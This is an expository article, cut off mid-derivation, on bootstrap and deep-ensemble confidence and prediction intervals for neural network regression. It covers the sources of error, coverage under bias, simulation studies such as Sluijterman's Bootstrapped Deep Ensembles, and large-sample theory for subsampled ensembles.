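# Bootstrap and Ensemble Intervals for Neural Network Regression: When Their Coverage Guarantees Hold

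## What an interval around a neural network's prediction should cover

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. In regression, each example pairs an input x with a numerical outcome y, such as the features of a house and its sale price, or the positions of the atoms in a molecule and its energy. After training, the network returns one number for any new input, with no margin of error. Statisticians usually get a margin of error by working out how much an estimate would vary if someone repeated the study. There is rarely a simple formula for this with neural networks, so a common approach is to train the network many times, on altered copies of the data or from different random starting weights, and turn the spread of the predictions into an interval. The bootstrap, which Efron (1979)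 introduced for statistics in general in *Bootstrap Methods*, is the best-known way of altering the data. An ensemble is a set of networks whose predictions are averaged. Whether the resulting interval contains the true value as often as its stated level depends first on which quantity the interval is meant to cover.

### Two targets

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, start from the standard model

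y = f(x) + ε,

where f(x), the regression function, is the true average outcome at input x, and ε is noise that averages to zero. The variance of the noise, σ²(x), may change with x. Write f̂(x) for the trained network's prediction. Its distance from a new observation then has two parts:

y − f̂(x) = [f(x) − f̂(x)] + ε.

Heskes uses this identity in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals* to distinguish confidence intervals from prediction intervals. A confidence interval accounts only for the bracketed term and should contain f(x), while a prediction interval accounts for the whole right-hand side and should contain a new observation y, so it has to be wider.

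Suppose a network predicts a price of 300, in thousands of dollars, for a certain kind of house. If the study were repeated with fresh data and a fresh training run, the prediction would vary with a standard deviation of 10, which is its standard error. The prices of houses with identical features vary around their average with a standard deviation of 40. If both errors are normal and the network is right on average, the 95% confidence interval for the average price is 300 ± 1.96 × 10, or about 280 to 320. The variances of independent errors add, so the 95% prediction interval for the price of one house is 300 ± 1.96 × √(10² + 40²), or about 219 to 381. Someone buying one house needs the prediction interval, while an economist studying the average price of such houses needs the confidence interval. With unlimited data, the confidence interval could shrink to a point, but the prediction interval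 would never get narrower than about 300 ± 78.

New observations are a poor check on a confidence interval. In the same example, a prediction interval that ignores the network's own error, 300 ± 78, still contains about 94% of new prices, so its coverage would hardly reveal a badly wrong standard error. A direct check would require f(x), which, as Sluijterman and colleagues point out, is unknown for a real data set.

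### Four sources of error

The network's own error has several causes, and refitting captures some of them and not others. Let D stand for the training set and γ for the randomness of training, meaning the initial weights and the order in which the computer processes the data. Averaged over new observations, training sets and training runs, the squared error at x is

E[(y − f̂)²] = σ² + (E[f̂] − f)² + Var_D(E_γ[f̂ | D]) + E_D[Var_γ(f̂ | D)].

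The terms are, in order, the noise, the squared bias, the data variance and the training variance. Bias is the gap between f(x) and the average prediction over all training sets and runs. Data variance is the variation due to which training set was drawn. Training variance is the variation that remains when the training set is fixed and only the random initialization and data order change. A confidence interval must account for the bias and both variances, and a prediction interval must also account for the noise. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) uses essentially the same split but calls the training variance "procedural".

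Averaging networks reduces only one of the four. For M networks trained on the same data from independent random starts, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, derive

variance of the average = data variance + (training variance) / M.

In the house example, suppose the standard error of 10 comes from a data variance of 64 and a training variance of 36. Averaging five networks reduces the training variance to 7.2, so the standard error falls to 8.4. Adding more networks cannot bring it below 8, because averaging leaves the data variance unchanged.

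Networks that differ only in their random start, as in a deep ensemble, vary by the training variance alone. Resampling the data for each network adds the data variance. Neither spread includes error that the networks share because they have the same architecture, as *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) notes for networks that generate samples. How much it matters to omit the data variance depends on the problem. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that training variance is often the larger of the two, whereas Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, found that data variance was larger in a simulation with fewer than 5,000 training points.

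Bias has two origins. The network may be too small to represent f, or the training procedure may prevent it from learning f. In the particle-physics study *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), small networks gave biased predictions, an ensemble of them had the same bias, and only more expressive networks reduced it much. Jiménez and colleagues found the second kind of bias in a deep ensemble trained on simulated data in which f oscillates rapidly at small x, where there is almost no noise. Regularisation, which keeps a network's fit smooth, prevented the networks from following the oscillations. All ten networks made similar errors, so their spread was small where the error was large.

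These networks also overestimated the noise variance in the same region, because they fitted it to their own squared residuals, which include squared bias. This error is bad for anyone who wants to know f, but it widens the prediction interval roughly where it needs widening. That is one reason prediction intervals tend to keep their coverage better than confidence intervals do when the network is biased.

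### What coverage means

Coverage is the share of repetitions in which an interval contains its target. Each repetition includes the entire experiment of drawing the data, training the network or networks, and constructing the interval. The nominal level, such as 95%, is the coverage the interval is designed to achieve. The interval varies between repetitions while the target f(x) is fixed, so any single interval either contains f(x) or does not.

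Pointwise coverage is coverage at one fixed input x. Average coverage, a much weaker property, is the average of pointwise coverage over randomly drawn inputs. For example, if intervals always contain their target for half of the inputs and contain it 90% of the time for the other half, their average coverage is 95%, but their coverage is not 95% at any input. Sluijterman and colleagues construct an example with f(x) = 0 and noise whose size changes with x. A constant-width prediction interval with a nominal level of 68% contained 65% of the observations, although it was too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise cautions that a coverage test on predictions does not establish coverage at a fixed input.

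The coverage of a confidence interval cannot be reliably estimated by counting the inputs covered within a single data set. Suppose f(x) = ax with unknown slope a, and we have an exact 95% confidence interval for a. Multiplying its endpoints by x gives an interval for f(x) at every x. If the interval for a contains the true slope, all of these intervals contain their targets, and if it does not, they all miss except at x = 0. The share of nonzero inputs covered is therefore either 100% or 0%, even though the procedure has exactly 95% coverage. A network's errors at different inputs are less tightly linked than this, but they are far from independent because they come from the same weights. Estimating coverage therefore requires repeating the experiment over many data sets, which in practice means simulating it.

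Guarantees also differ in the sample sizes they apply to. An asymptotic guarantee means that coverage tends to the nominal level as the number of training points n goes to infinity, but it doesn't specify how close coverage is at, say, n = 500. A finite-sample guarantee holds at every n. Finite-sample guarantees exist for prediction intervals and average coverage, for example through the jackknife+, a modification of the jackknife described below. Guarantees for confidence intervals are mostly asymptotic, and their target may not be f itself. Huang and colleagues, for example, target the function that an idealised average of networks would approach with infinite data. That function equals f only if the approximation error is negligible, which they argue is usually true for very wide networks.

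### Resampling recipes

Each of the six recipes takes n training pairs and produces a set of predictions at x from refitted models. The recipes also apply to much simpler models, such as linear regression.

- Pairs bootstrap: draw n pairs at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all, train a network on the draw, and repeat. Any given pair misses a draw with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, about 37%. Heskes puts the left-out pairs to use by stopping each training run when the error on them starts to rise.
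- Residual bootstrap: keep the inputs, compute the residuals yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ), subtract their mean, and make new outcomes by adding a randomly drawn residual to each fitted value f̂(xᵢ). Any residual can land on any input, so the noise must have the same distribution everywhere.
- Wild bootstrap: leave each residual at its own input and multiply it by a random factor with mean 0 and variance 1, for instance +1 or −1 on the toss of a coin. Noisy regions stay noisy.
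- Parametric bootstrap: fit a model of the noise as well, commonly a normal distribution with variance σ̂²(x), and simulate new outcomes from it around f̂(xᵢ).
- Subsampling: draw m pairs, fewer than n, without replacement. Networks trained on m points vary more than networks trained on n, so one must scale the spread down, and for that one must know how fast the error shrinks with n.
- Jackknife: leave out one pair at a time, which takes n trainings. The standard error is the square root of (n − 1)/n times the sum of squared deviations of the n predictions from their mean.

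The choice between resampling pairs and resampling residuals matters most when the noise is uneven. Rivals and Personnaz point out in *Construction of Confidence Intervals in Neural Modeling Using a Linear Taylor Expansion* that the pairs bootstrap remains usable in that case and the residual bootstrap does not. However, the pairs bootstrap changes the inputs from draw to draw, and Heskes warns that its intervals may be too wide if an experimenter fixed the inputs in advance. The residual and wild bootstraps have another problem with flexible networks. If a network fits its training data too closely, its residuals are smaller than the noise, so the outcomes generated from them vary too little.

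The jackknife, which Efron showed to be a linear approximation to the bootstrap, can overstate the variance of a prediction when training is random. Removing one training point in a thousand barely changes the prediction, so the jackknife formula scales up these small changes to estimate the sampling variance. If each refit also starts from new random weights, the formula scales up the training variance too, by a factor of roughly n, the number of training points.

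### From refits to an interval

There are two common ways to turn B refitted predictions at x into a 95% confidence interval. The percentile interval is the range of the middle 95% of the predictions. The other interval is f̂(x) ± q·s*, where s* is the standard deviation of the predictions, known as the bootstrap standard error. The multiplier q is 1.96 under a normal distribution, or somewhat more under Student's t distribution, which allows for the error in s*.

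In an example from *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014), ten half-hours of television averaged 9.21 minutes of commercials each. The means of 10,000 resamples had a standard deviation of 0.416, and their middle 95%, the percentile interval, ran from 8.38 to 9.99. Taking the sample mean plus or minus 2.26 bootstrap standard errors, where 2.26 is the t multiplier for ten observations, gives a wider interval of 8.27 to 10.15. The percentile interval is too short in samples this small. The bootstrap standard error is also slightly low, compared with 0.441 from the textbook formula.

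Ten thousand resamples take little computing time for an average but a great deal for a network. Heskes recommends 20 to 50 networks. With 25 refits, the outer 2.5% on each side amounts to less than one network, so percentiles can't be used, and the natural choice is to multiply the standard error by a quantile, q. Heskes takes q from the t distribution and centres the interval on the average of the refitted networks, not on the original fit.

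If the prediction is an average of M networks, the matching bootstrap would retrain all M on every resample. With five networks and 50 resamples, this requires 250 training runs, and Huang and colleagues treat this multiplied computation as one of the main obstacles to the approach. Using the spread of single networks requires less computation, but that spread includes the full training variance, while the average contains only 1/M of it.

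A prediction interval also needs an estimate of the noise variance. Heskes computes the squared residual of each left-out pair using only networks that did not train on it, subtracts the variance of the network predictions, and fits a second small network to what remains.

### The condition behind every bootstrap

All these recipes replace something unknown with something computable. In the bootstrap, the data set (or a model fitted to it) takes the place of the population, and the original fit takes the place of the truth. The substitution works if

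f̂*(x) − f̂(x), over refits with the data held fixed, has nearly the same distribution as f̂(x) − f(x), over repetitions of the study.

The refits must vary around the original fit in the same way that the original fit varies around f. Statisticians call the formal version of this condition consistency. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (Horowitz, 2018) defines it as requiring that, as n grows, the largest gap between the bootstrap's distribution function and the limiting distribution function of the true error goes to zero in probability. For statistics that behave like averages, Enno Mammen proved that the bootstrap is consistent exactly when the statistic, suitably centred and scaled, is asymptotically normal, which makes consistency easy to check.

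The condition can fail in very simple problems. For example, suppose the largest of n observations, drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown upper limit, is used to estimate that limit. The estimate always falls below the true limit, but about 63% of bootstrap samples contain the largest observation, so the "error" in those refits is exactly zero, however large n is. Subsampling avoids many such failures because a draw without replacement is a real, though smaller, sample from the population. Horowitz explains that subsampling is consistent under much weaker conditions than the bootstrap.

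*Assessing and Improving Neural Network Predictions by the Bootstrap Algorithm*, an early application of the bootstrap to neural networks, relies on the same premise that the resampling distribution approximates the true one well. Dependence between data points is one way this premise can fail. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) found that a bootstrap ensemble was overconfident. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the training data were successive snapshots of simulated molecular motion. Near-duplicates of a left-out snapshot stay in the sample, so the refitted networks differ too little.

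Bias is a more general problem, because the refits cluster around the original fit rather than around f. Suppose a smooth method recovers on average 80% of the height of a sharp peak. If the peak is 10 units high, the fits average 8 and the bias is −2. Refits on resampled pairs use the same outcomes and also average about 8, which suggests no bias. Refits on a residual bootstrap start from a curve that is 8 high and flatten it to 6.4, which suggests a bias of −1.6. This estimate is closer to the true bias, but a plain standard error leaves it out because it measures only spread.

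### What bias costs

The loss of coverage is easy to calculate when everything else is perfect. Let f̂(x) be normal with standard error s and bias b, and let the interval be f̂(x) ± 1.96s, which has exactly the right width for an unbiased estimate. It contains f(x) when f̂(x) lies within 1.96s of f(x). With δ = b/s and Φ for the normal cumulative distribution function, this happens with probability

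Φ(1.96 − δ) − Φ(−1.96 − δ).

At δ = 1 this is Φ(0.96) − Φ(−2.96), about 0.83. At δ = 2 it is Φ(−0.04) − Φ(−3.96), about 0.48. The last column below shows the same formula for the house's prediction interval, where the bias is divided by a total standard deviation of 41 instead of 10.

| Bias, in standard errors | Coverage of the 95% confidence interval | Coverage of the 95% prediction interval (house example) |
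|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 95% |
| 1 | 83% | 94% |
| 2 | 48% | 92% |
| 3 | 15% | 89% |

A bias that makes the confidence interval's coverage far too low therefore lowers the prediction interval's coverage by only a few percentage points. More data can reduce the confidence interval's coverage further. Suppose the bias stays at 5 while the standard error falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5, as it would in a textbook problem each time the sample size quadruples. Coverage of f(x) then drops from 92% to 83% to 48%. An asymptotic guarantee for this kind of interval therefore requires that the bias shrink faster than the standard error, not just that both go to zero.

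Heskes assumes negligible bias as a "working hypothesis" and concedes that this generally makes the confidence intervals too narrow. He adds that anyone who could compute the bias should first use it to correct the prediction. Sluijterman and colleagues warn that coverage can become very low when all members of an ensemble share a bias.

### Why networks are harder than linear regression

Neural networks lack four convenient properties of ordinary linear regression with a correct model. In that setting, the least-squares fit is unbiased, the data determine its coefficients uniquely, the computer returns the same answer each time, and a short formula gives the standard error.

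Many settings of a neural network's weights produce the same function. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. So does flipping the signs of all weights into and out of a neuron whose activation function is odd, such as tanh. A network with eight such neurons in one hidden layer has 2⁸ × 8!, or more than ten million, equivalent settings. An interval for an individual weight therefore means little, and one has to compute intervals for the predictions instead.

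Rivals and Personnaz show that the classical formula can still serve for small networks. They treat the network as linear in its weights near the fitted values and obtain

f̂(x) ± t·s·√(zᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹z),

where z holds the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the weights, Z holds the same derivatives at the training inputs, s² estimates the noise variance, and t is a Student quantile. This takes one successful training where the bootstrap takes perhaps a hundred. But the network has to be able to represent f, the training has to reach the best possible fit, and the data have to be plentiful enough for the linear approximation to hold. On an industrial data set of 69 points, their checks flagged overfitting in every network with more than four hidden neurons. In an overparameterised network, one with more weights than training points, the matrix ZᵀZ has no inverse and the formula is not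 even defined.

Training is also random, because the error it minimises has many local minima and the one a run reaches depends on the starting weights. Tibshirani (1996), in *A Comparison of Some Error Estimates for Neural Network Models*, compared formula-based standard errors with bootstrap ones and found that the bootstrap did best, partly because its refits capture the variability from the starting weights. Huang and colleagues note that the variance from training and the variance from the data depend on each other, so resampling around an ensemble requires care.

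Finally, the fits are biased. With a finite sample, Heskes's networks, like almost any other model, tend to smooth over sharp peaks. A larger network can remove the bias that comes from limited capacity, but early stopping and penalties on large weights can still pull predictions away from f, even when some setting of the weights would reproduce f exactly.

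## Simulations with a known true function

Because f(x) is unknown for real data, only a simulation can test a confidence interval at a given input. The experimenter chooses f and the noise, then repeatedly generates a new training set, retrains the networks and checks whether the interval contains the true f(x).

Sluijterman (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning Models*, a doctoral thesis, sets out a procedure for this. One fixes a set of test inputs, then simulates a training set and builds an interval at every test input, typically 100 times over. The coverage at x is the fraction of the 100 intervals that contain f(x). A single number then summarises the test inputs:

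score = average over test inputs of (coverage at x − nominal level)².

This is a version of the Brier score, and lower is better. Coverage that is too high at one input does not offset coverage that is too low at another. The square root of the score is the typical distance between measured and nominal coverage. Even an interval with exactly 80% coverage at every input would score about 0.0016, a distance of about 4 percentage points, because coverage estimated from 100 repetitions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04. An 80% interval that never contained f(x) would score 0.64.

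Testing prediction intervals also takes repeated simulations, even though they can be checked against real observations. Sluijterman fitted a straight line to 25 simulated points and computed an 80% prediction interval with the textbook formula, which is exact in this setting. Over 500 repetitions, the share of test observations inside the intervals ranged from 58% to 92%.

The experimenter still has to choose f. A formula gives full control but may not resemble any real problem. The experimenter can instead fit a flexible model to a real data set and use the fitted model as f, which keeps the real inputs and a similar difficulty. A very large data set can also be split into 100 training sets, but f then stays unknown, so this tests only prediction intervals.

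### Early recipes under repeated simulation

Tibshirani's 1996 comparison covered standard errors, while Heskes's 1997 method also constructs intervals. Sluijterman tested an implementation of Heskes's method with the true function f(x) = (2x − 1)³, inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 1,000 training points. Each repetition used 50 networks trained on separate pairs-bootstrap samples.

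The prediction intervals contained close to the nominal share of new observations in each of the 100 repetitions. The confidence intervals performed much worse, containing f(x) in every repetition at some inputs and in hardly any at others.

The formula accounts for some of the excess coverage because it bases the width on the spread of the individual networks' predictions, which is too large for an interval centred on their average. Bias is the likely cause at the inputs where the intervals nearly always missed, since excess width cannot explain those misses.

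In a harder simulation, based on house-price data from the Boston suburbs, the same method gave 80% confidence intervals whose coverage was consistently too low. The score was 0.147, which means that coverage was typically 38 percentage points from the nominal level.

Uneven noise caused a separate problem because Sluijterman's implementation assumes the same noise variance everywhere. When the standard deviation of the noise was 0.1 + x², the 90% prediction intervals still contained about the right share of observations overall, but they were too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others. They scored 0.011, compared with 0.0011 for a competing method that estimates the noise at each input, as deep ensembles also do.

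### What a deep ensemble's spread measures

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). Each network has two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a noise variance σ²(x). To keep the variance positive, they pass the second output through the function log(1 + eᶻ) and add a tiny constant, such as 10⁻⁶. Training minimises the average over the training pairs of

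½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)),

which is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, up to a constant. The second term alone would push the variance towards infinity, and the first term prevents this. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero shows that the best σ²(x) equals the average squared residual at x.

The ensemble consists of M such networks, trained on the same data from different random starts and with the data in different orders. The method treats their M normal distributions as an equal mixture, whose mean and variance are

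f̂\*(x) = (1/M) Σ f̂ᵢ(x),

σ̂\*²(x) = (1/M) Σ σ̂ᵢ²(x) + (1/M) Σ (f̂ᵢ(x) − f̂\*(x))².

Here f̂ᵢ and σ̂ᵢ² are the outputs of network i. The 95% prediction interval is f̂\* ± 1.96σ̂\*. For comparison, Sluijterman and colleagues compute a confidence interval by dropping the noise term, keeping the spread of the means, and replacing 1.96 with a quantile of the t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom.

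That spread leaves something out. Ignoring bias, write each network's prediction as

f̂ᵢ = f + D + Tᵢ,

where D is the error due to the training set and Tᵢ is the error due to the random start and data order of network i. All members share D, so it cancels from f̂ᵢ − f̂\*. The spread therefore estimates the training variance V_T and contains no information about the data variance V_D, however many networks there are. The average, by contrast, has the variance given earlier, V_D + V_T/M. With five networks, the spread is at least as large as this only if the data variance is no more than 80% of the training variance.

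Dividing the spread by M, as one would for the mean of M independent measurements, gives V_T/M, which is only one part of the variance needed. As M grows, the interval shrinks to a point, but the error still includes the full data variance.

In a simulation based on concrete-strength data, Sluijterman and colleagues estimated an average training variance of 6.45 and an average data variance of 6.02. With these values, the average of five networks would have a variance of 6.02 + 6.45/5 = 7.31 and a standard error of 2.70.

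- A nominal 95% interval built from the raw spread extends 1.96 × √6.45 = 4.98 on each side. That is 1.84 standard errors, and coverage is about 93%.
- An interval built from the spread divided by five extends 1.96 × √1.29 = 2.23 on each side. That is 0.82 standard errors, and coverage is about 59%.

These figures apply when the spread is known, but five networks give only a rough estimate of it. The t distribution accounts for this with a multiplier of 2.78. With that multiplier and the sample variance (divisor M − 1), coverage is about 94% and 69%.

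The raw spread does well here by coincidence. It includes all of the training variance, although only a fifth of it matters, and this excess nearly makes up for the data variance it leaves out. If the data variance were four times as large, the first interval would cover f(x) only about 68% of the time.

### Adding the data variance back

The obvious fix is to train each member on its own bootstrap sample. Sluijterman and colleagues report that the inventors of deep ensembles found this made performance worse. The usual explanation is that a bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct data points than the full data set. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) tested this explanation in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* and found that bootstrapped ensembles had no advantage over simpler baselines even after adjusting for the number of distinct points. Their result suggests that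 the loss of distinct points does not fully explain the worse performance, although Sluijterman's thesis cites them as blaming it.

They tested small ensembles on problems with little noise and scored the predictions against individual new outcomes. Data variance may matter little in such problems, and a wrong standard error for f(x) barely affects the fit to new outcomes. The result is a good reason not to expect bootstrapping to make predictions more accurate, but weak evidence about the coverage of confidence intervals.

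Sluijterman and colleagues leave the deep ensemble's prediction as it is and estimate the missing variance separately. Their method, Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles, works as follows:

1. Train M networks as in a deep ensemble. For each one, save a copy of the network at the point where a fraction r of the training remains.
2. For each network, simulate new outcomes at the training inputs from a normal distribution with mean f̂ᵢ(x) and variance σ̂ᵢ²(x).
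3. Return to the saved copy and repeat the last part of the training on the new outcomes. Call the retrained network f̃ᵢ.
4. Estimate the data variance by V̂_D = (1/M) Σ (f̃ᵢ − f̂ᵢ)², and the training variance V̂_T by the sample variance of the original f̂ᵢ.
5. Report f̂\* ± t·√(V̂_D + V̂_T/M), where t is a quantile of the t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom.

This is a parametric bootstrap in which retraining starts from a copy of the network saved late in training. The retrained network is therefore more likely to stay near the original local minimum, which the new outcomes have shifted slightly. A network retrained from scratch would probably end in a different minimum, so its distance from the original would include training variance. With M = 5 and r = 0.3, the procedure requires the equivalent of 6.5 training runs, compared with 250 for the full bootstrap of a five-network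 ensemble.

For a prediction interval, the method repeatedly draws a value of f(x) from the t distribution above and adds normal noise with the average estimated variance. The outer percentiles of the results are the interval's endpoints.

### The coverage theorem and its assumptions

Sluijterman and colleagues prove that the confidence interval has at least its nominal coverage at every x under two assumptions. First, D and the Tᵢ are independent and normal with mean zero, which rules out bias. Second, each retraining difference f̃ᵢ − f̂ᵢ is normal with mean zero and variance exactly V_D. The proof also treats these differences as independent of one another and of the original errors.

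The proof is short. Under these assumptions, the squared error of f̂\* divided by its estimated variance has the same distribution as

Z² / (γW_T + (1 − γ)W_D),

where Z is standard normal, γ is the share of V_T/M in the total variance, and W_T and W_D are chi-squared variables divided by their degrees of freedom, M − 1 and M. The interval misses f(x) when this ratio exceeds t². The probability of a miss is a convex function of γ, so it is largest at γ = 0 or γ = 1. At those two extremes the ratio is the square of a t variable with M or M − 1 degrees of freedom. The quantile for M − 1 is the larger of the two, so it is large enough in both cases and for every γ in between.

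The theorem holds for small ensembles and does not need n to go to infinity, but its second assumption is a strong form of the condition every bootstrap relies on. Sluijterman and colleagues support the assumptions with large-sample theory for ordinary parametric models, and say they are impossible to prove for a neural network.

The second assumption also depends on r. With r = 0 there is no retraining and the estimated data variance is zero, while with r = 1 the estimate includes training variance. In one simulation, raising r from 0.1 to 0.4 widened the 80% confidence intervals from 2.84 to 3.70 and improved the score from 0.115 to 0.061. The best score came from the largest r tried, so theory does not determine how wide the interval should be. Sluijterman and colleagues recommend values between 0.2 and 0.4.

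They also trained 50 networks on freshly simulated outcomes and compared the variance of those networks with the estimate V̂_D + V̂_T. The estimate was 2.43 against a true value of 2.44 for the Boston data, 12.47 against 13.03 for concrete, and 0.95 against 0.92 for building energy efficiency. For Kin8nm, a robot arm data set, it was 0.0033 against 0.0027, which is 22% too high. Partial retraining therefore estimates the variance roughly correctly when averaged over inputs.

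Retraining on simulated outcomes can also reveal overfitting. Sluijterman and colleagues trained large networks on seven points of pure noise. All members of the deep ensemble fitted the same noise, so its confidence intervals almost vanished at the data points. The retrained networks fitted different noise, which kept the new intervals wide. But if the networks fit the data so closely that the estimated noise variance σ̂ᵢ² approaches zero, the simulated outcomes hardly differ from the fitted values and both methods fail.

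### Eight simulated data sets

In their main test, Sluijterman and colleagues fitted a random forest to each of eight standard regression data sets and treated it as the true function f. They fitted a second forest to the squared residuals and used it as the true noise variance. For each data set, they then simulated 100 sets of normally distributed outcomes. On each simulated set, they trained ensembles of five networks with three hidden layers and built 80% intervals.

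The table shows the typical distance, in percentage points, between the coverage of the confidence intervals and 80%. The values are square roots of the scores in Sluijterman's thesis, which revises a few of the original scores. A perfect method would have a value of about 4.

| Simulation based on | Data points | Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles | Deep ensemble | Pairs bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
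| Boston (house prices) | 506 | 28 | 33 | 43 |
| Concrete (strength) | 1,030 | 16 | 29 | 57 |
| Energy (buildings) | 768 | 20 | 26 | 61 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 8,192 | 9 | 8 | 72 |
| Naval (ship propulsion) | 11,934 | 15 | 21 | 77 |
| Power (plant output) | 9,568 | 29 | 35 | 57 |
| Yacht (hull resistance) | 308 | 34 | 38 | 47 |
| Wine (quality) | 1,599 | 9 | 16 | 29 |

Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles did better than the ordinary deep ensemble on seven of the eight data sets, and the two were nearly equal on Kin8nm. But on six of the eight, coverage was still typically at least 15 percentage points away from the nominal level.

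The data variance that the deep ensemble omits explains only part of its poor coverage. In the Boston simulation, the average training variance was 1.52 and the average data variance was 0.91, so the average of five networks had a variance of 0.91 + 1.52/5 = 1.21. The deep ensemble's variance estimate divides by M = 5 instead of M − 1, so it averages 0.8 × 1.52 = 1.22. Its intervals should therefore have had about the right width, yet coverage was typically off by 33 percentage points. Averages can hide inputs where the data variance is much larger than the training variance, but there is also direct evidence of bias.

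Sluijterman and colleagues recorded the errors of one network at each Boston test input over the 100 repetitions. At most inputs, the errors were roughly normal, with a slightly larger variance than the retraining differences, as the assumptions imply. At some inputs, the errors clustered well away from zero. Coverage there was low for both kinds of ensemble, but somewhat higher for Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles, because wider intervals raise coverage whatever the source of the error.

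Some of this bias comes from the choice of f. A random forest is a step function, which is hard for a small network to reproduce. When Sluijterman and colleagues replaced the forest with a trained network of the same architecture as the ensemble members, the scores for 90% confidence intervals on the Boston data improved from 0.080 to 0.028 for Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles and from 0.11 to 0.031 for deep ensembles. The forest scores come from runs without regularisation, which made little difference. The advantage of Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles nearly disappeared, and coverage was still typically about 17 points from 90%. Using forests as the true function therefore accounts for part of the improvement in the main test.

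More data did not guarantee better coverage. Power has more than nine times as many data points as Concrete, but its confidence intervals had much worse coverage. Power's prediction intervals were typically within 3 points of the nominal level, compared with 29 points for its confidence intervals. Prediction intervals from Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles were closer to their nominal level than the method's confidence intervals on every data set except Wine.

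The assumption of normal noise mattered less than bias. Drawing the noise from a heavy-tailed t distribution barely changed the confidence-interval scores, but a very skewed gamma distribution made them clearly worse.

### The puzzling pairs-bootstrap scores

The last column of the table deserves little weight. For Kin8nm, the original paper reports a pairs-bootstrap score of 0.62 with an average interval width of 0.12, while Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles have a score of 0.0078 and an average width of 0.17. In the thesis, the pairs-bootstrap score is 0.51, with almost the same width. A score of 0.62 means that the 80% intervals almost never contained f(x). Their narrowness cannot explain this, because if an interval of width 0.17 around an unbiased prediction has 80% coverage, one of width 0.12 around the same prediction has about 63%.

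The predictions at the centre of these intervals must have been poor. Their root-mean-square error on new outcomes was 0.29, compared with 0.22 for the deep ensemble. Noise adds the same amount to both squared errors, so the difference between them, about 0.036, is the bootstrap's extra squared error in estimating f. The bootstrap predictions were therefore typically at least 0.19 away from f(x), more than three times the interval's half-width.

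Sluijterman and colleagues attribute the larger error to the smaller number of distinct points in each bootstrap sample. That effect would be surprisingly large for a data set of this size. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the formula for the intervals in this comparison. The formula Sluijterman uses elsewhere in the thesis, based on the raw spread of single networks, should produce intervals that are too wide when bias is small. Until someone repeats the experiment and documents each step, these scores are evidence about only one implementation of the pairs bootstrap.

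The Boston result is easier to believe because the separate test of Heskes's recipe also found coverage far from its nominal level. That test used 50 networks and a different forest as the true function, and coverage was off by 38 percentage points, compared with 43 for Boston.

### Measuring refits from an average network

*Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning* (Arie and Gorfine, 2024) keeps the pairs bootstrap but corrects how it handles training variance. The ordinary version compares each refitted network with the network trained on the original data. Each network has its own random training error, so the variance of the difference is V_D + 2V_T, ignoring any covariance between the two sources of error. The error of a single network has variance of only V_D + V_T. With the variances from the concrete example, the bootstrap would give a variance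 of 18.92 instead of the correct 12.47, and a nominal 95% interval would have about 98% coverage.

Their solution is to compare the refits with the average of many networks trained on the original data, because averaging removes almost all of the training error. They use 100 networks for the average and 200 refits, or 300 training runs in total. The resulting interval is for a single network's prediction. The average is a more accurate prediction, but they consider that computing an interval for it with this method would take too much computation. Taking the standard deviation of the refits around their own mean would also avoid counting the training variance twice.

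Arie and Gorfine tested the method on survival data, which record the time until an event such as death and are incomplete for people who leave the study early. The network estimates a curve that gives the probability of a person surviving beyond each point in time. The interval becomes a band that must contain the whole true curve, which is a stricter requirement than covering f(x) at one input. The problem differs from ordinary regression, but data variance, training variance and bias play the same roles.

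Arie and Gorfine simulated five settings with 1,000 to 10,000 observations and repeated each experiment 100 times. Bands from the ordinary bootstrap covered the true curves too often in every setting, as the calculation above suggests. The corrected bands were narrower, and their coverage was reasonably close to nominal, though the most complex setting required a six-layer network to reach that coverage. In the published version, they conclude that the method is accurate when the network is deep enough to make bias minimal, and they report undercoverage of up to 8% when it is not.

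That error is much smaller than most in the table above, but it isn't comparable to them. Arie and Gorfine report average coverage over 1,000 test individuals, so the shortfall for a particular person could be well above 8%.

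## Large-sample theorems for networks trained on subsamples

A theorem can apply to a whole class of functions, not just those chosen for a simulation, but it requires assumptions about the data, the network and the training. Some of the most explicit proofs concern ensembles in which each network trains on a different subsample of the data. The average prediction of such an ensemble is a U-statistic, a kind of average that Wassily Hoeffding studied in the 1940s, and his theory explains why it is often approximately normally distributed.

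### Why the average is approximately normal

A U-statistic is the average of a function of r data points over every subset of size r, where the function doesn't depend on the order of the points. The usual sample variance, for example, is the average of (y₁ − y₂)²/2 over all pairs. In a subsampled ensemble, the function is the prediction at x of a network trained on the r points.

Hoeffding's decomposition splits such a prediction into separate contributions:

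f̂(x; z₁, …, z_r) − E[f̂(x)] = Σ T₁(zᵢ) + Σ T₂(zᵢ, zⱼ) + … + T_r(z₁, …, z_r).

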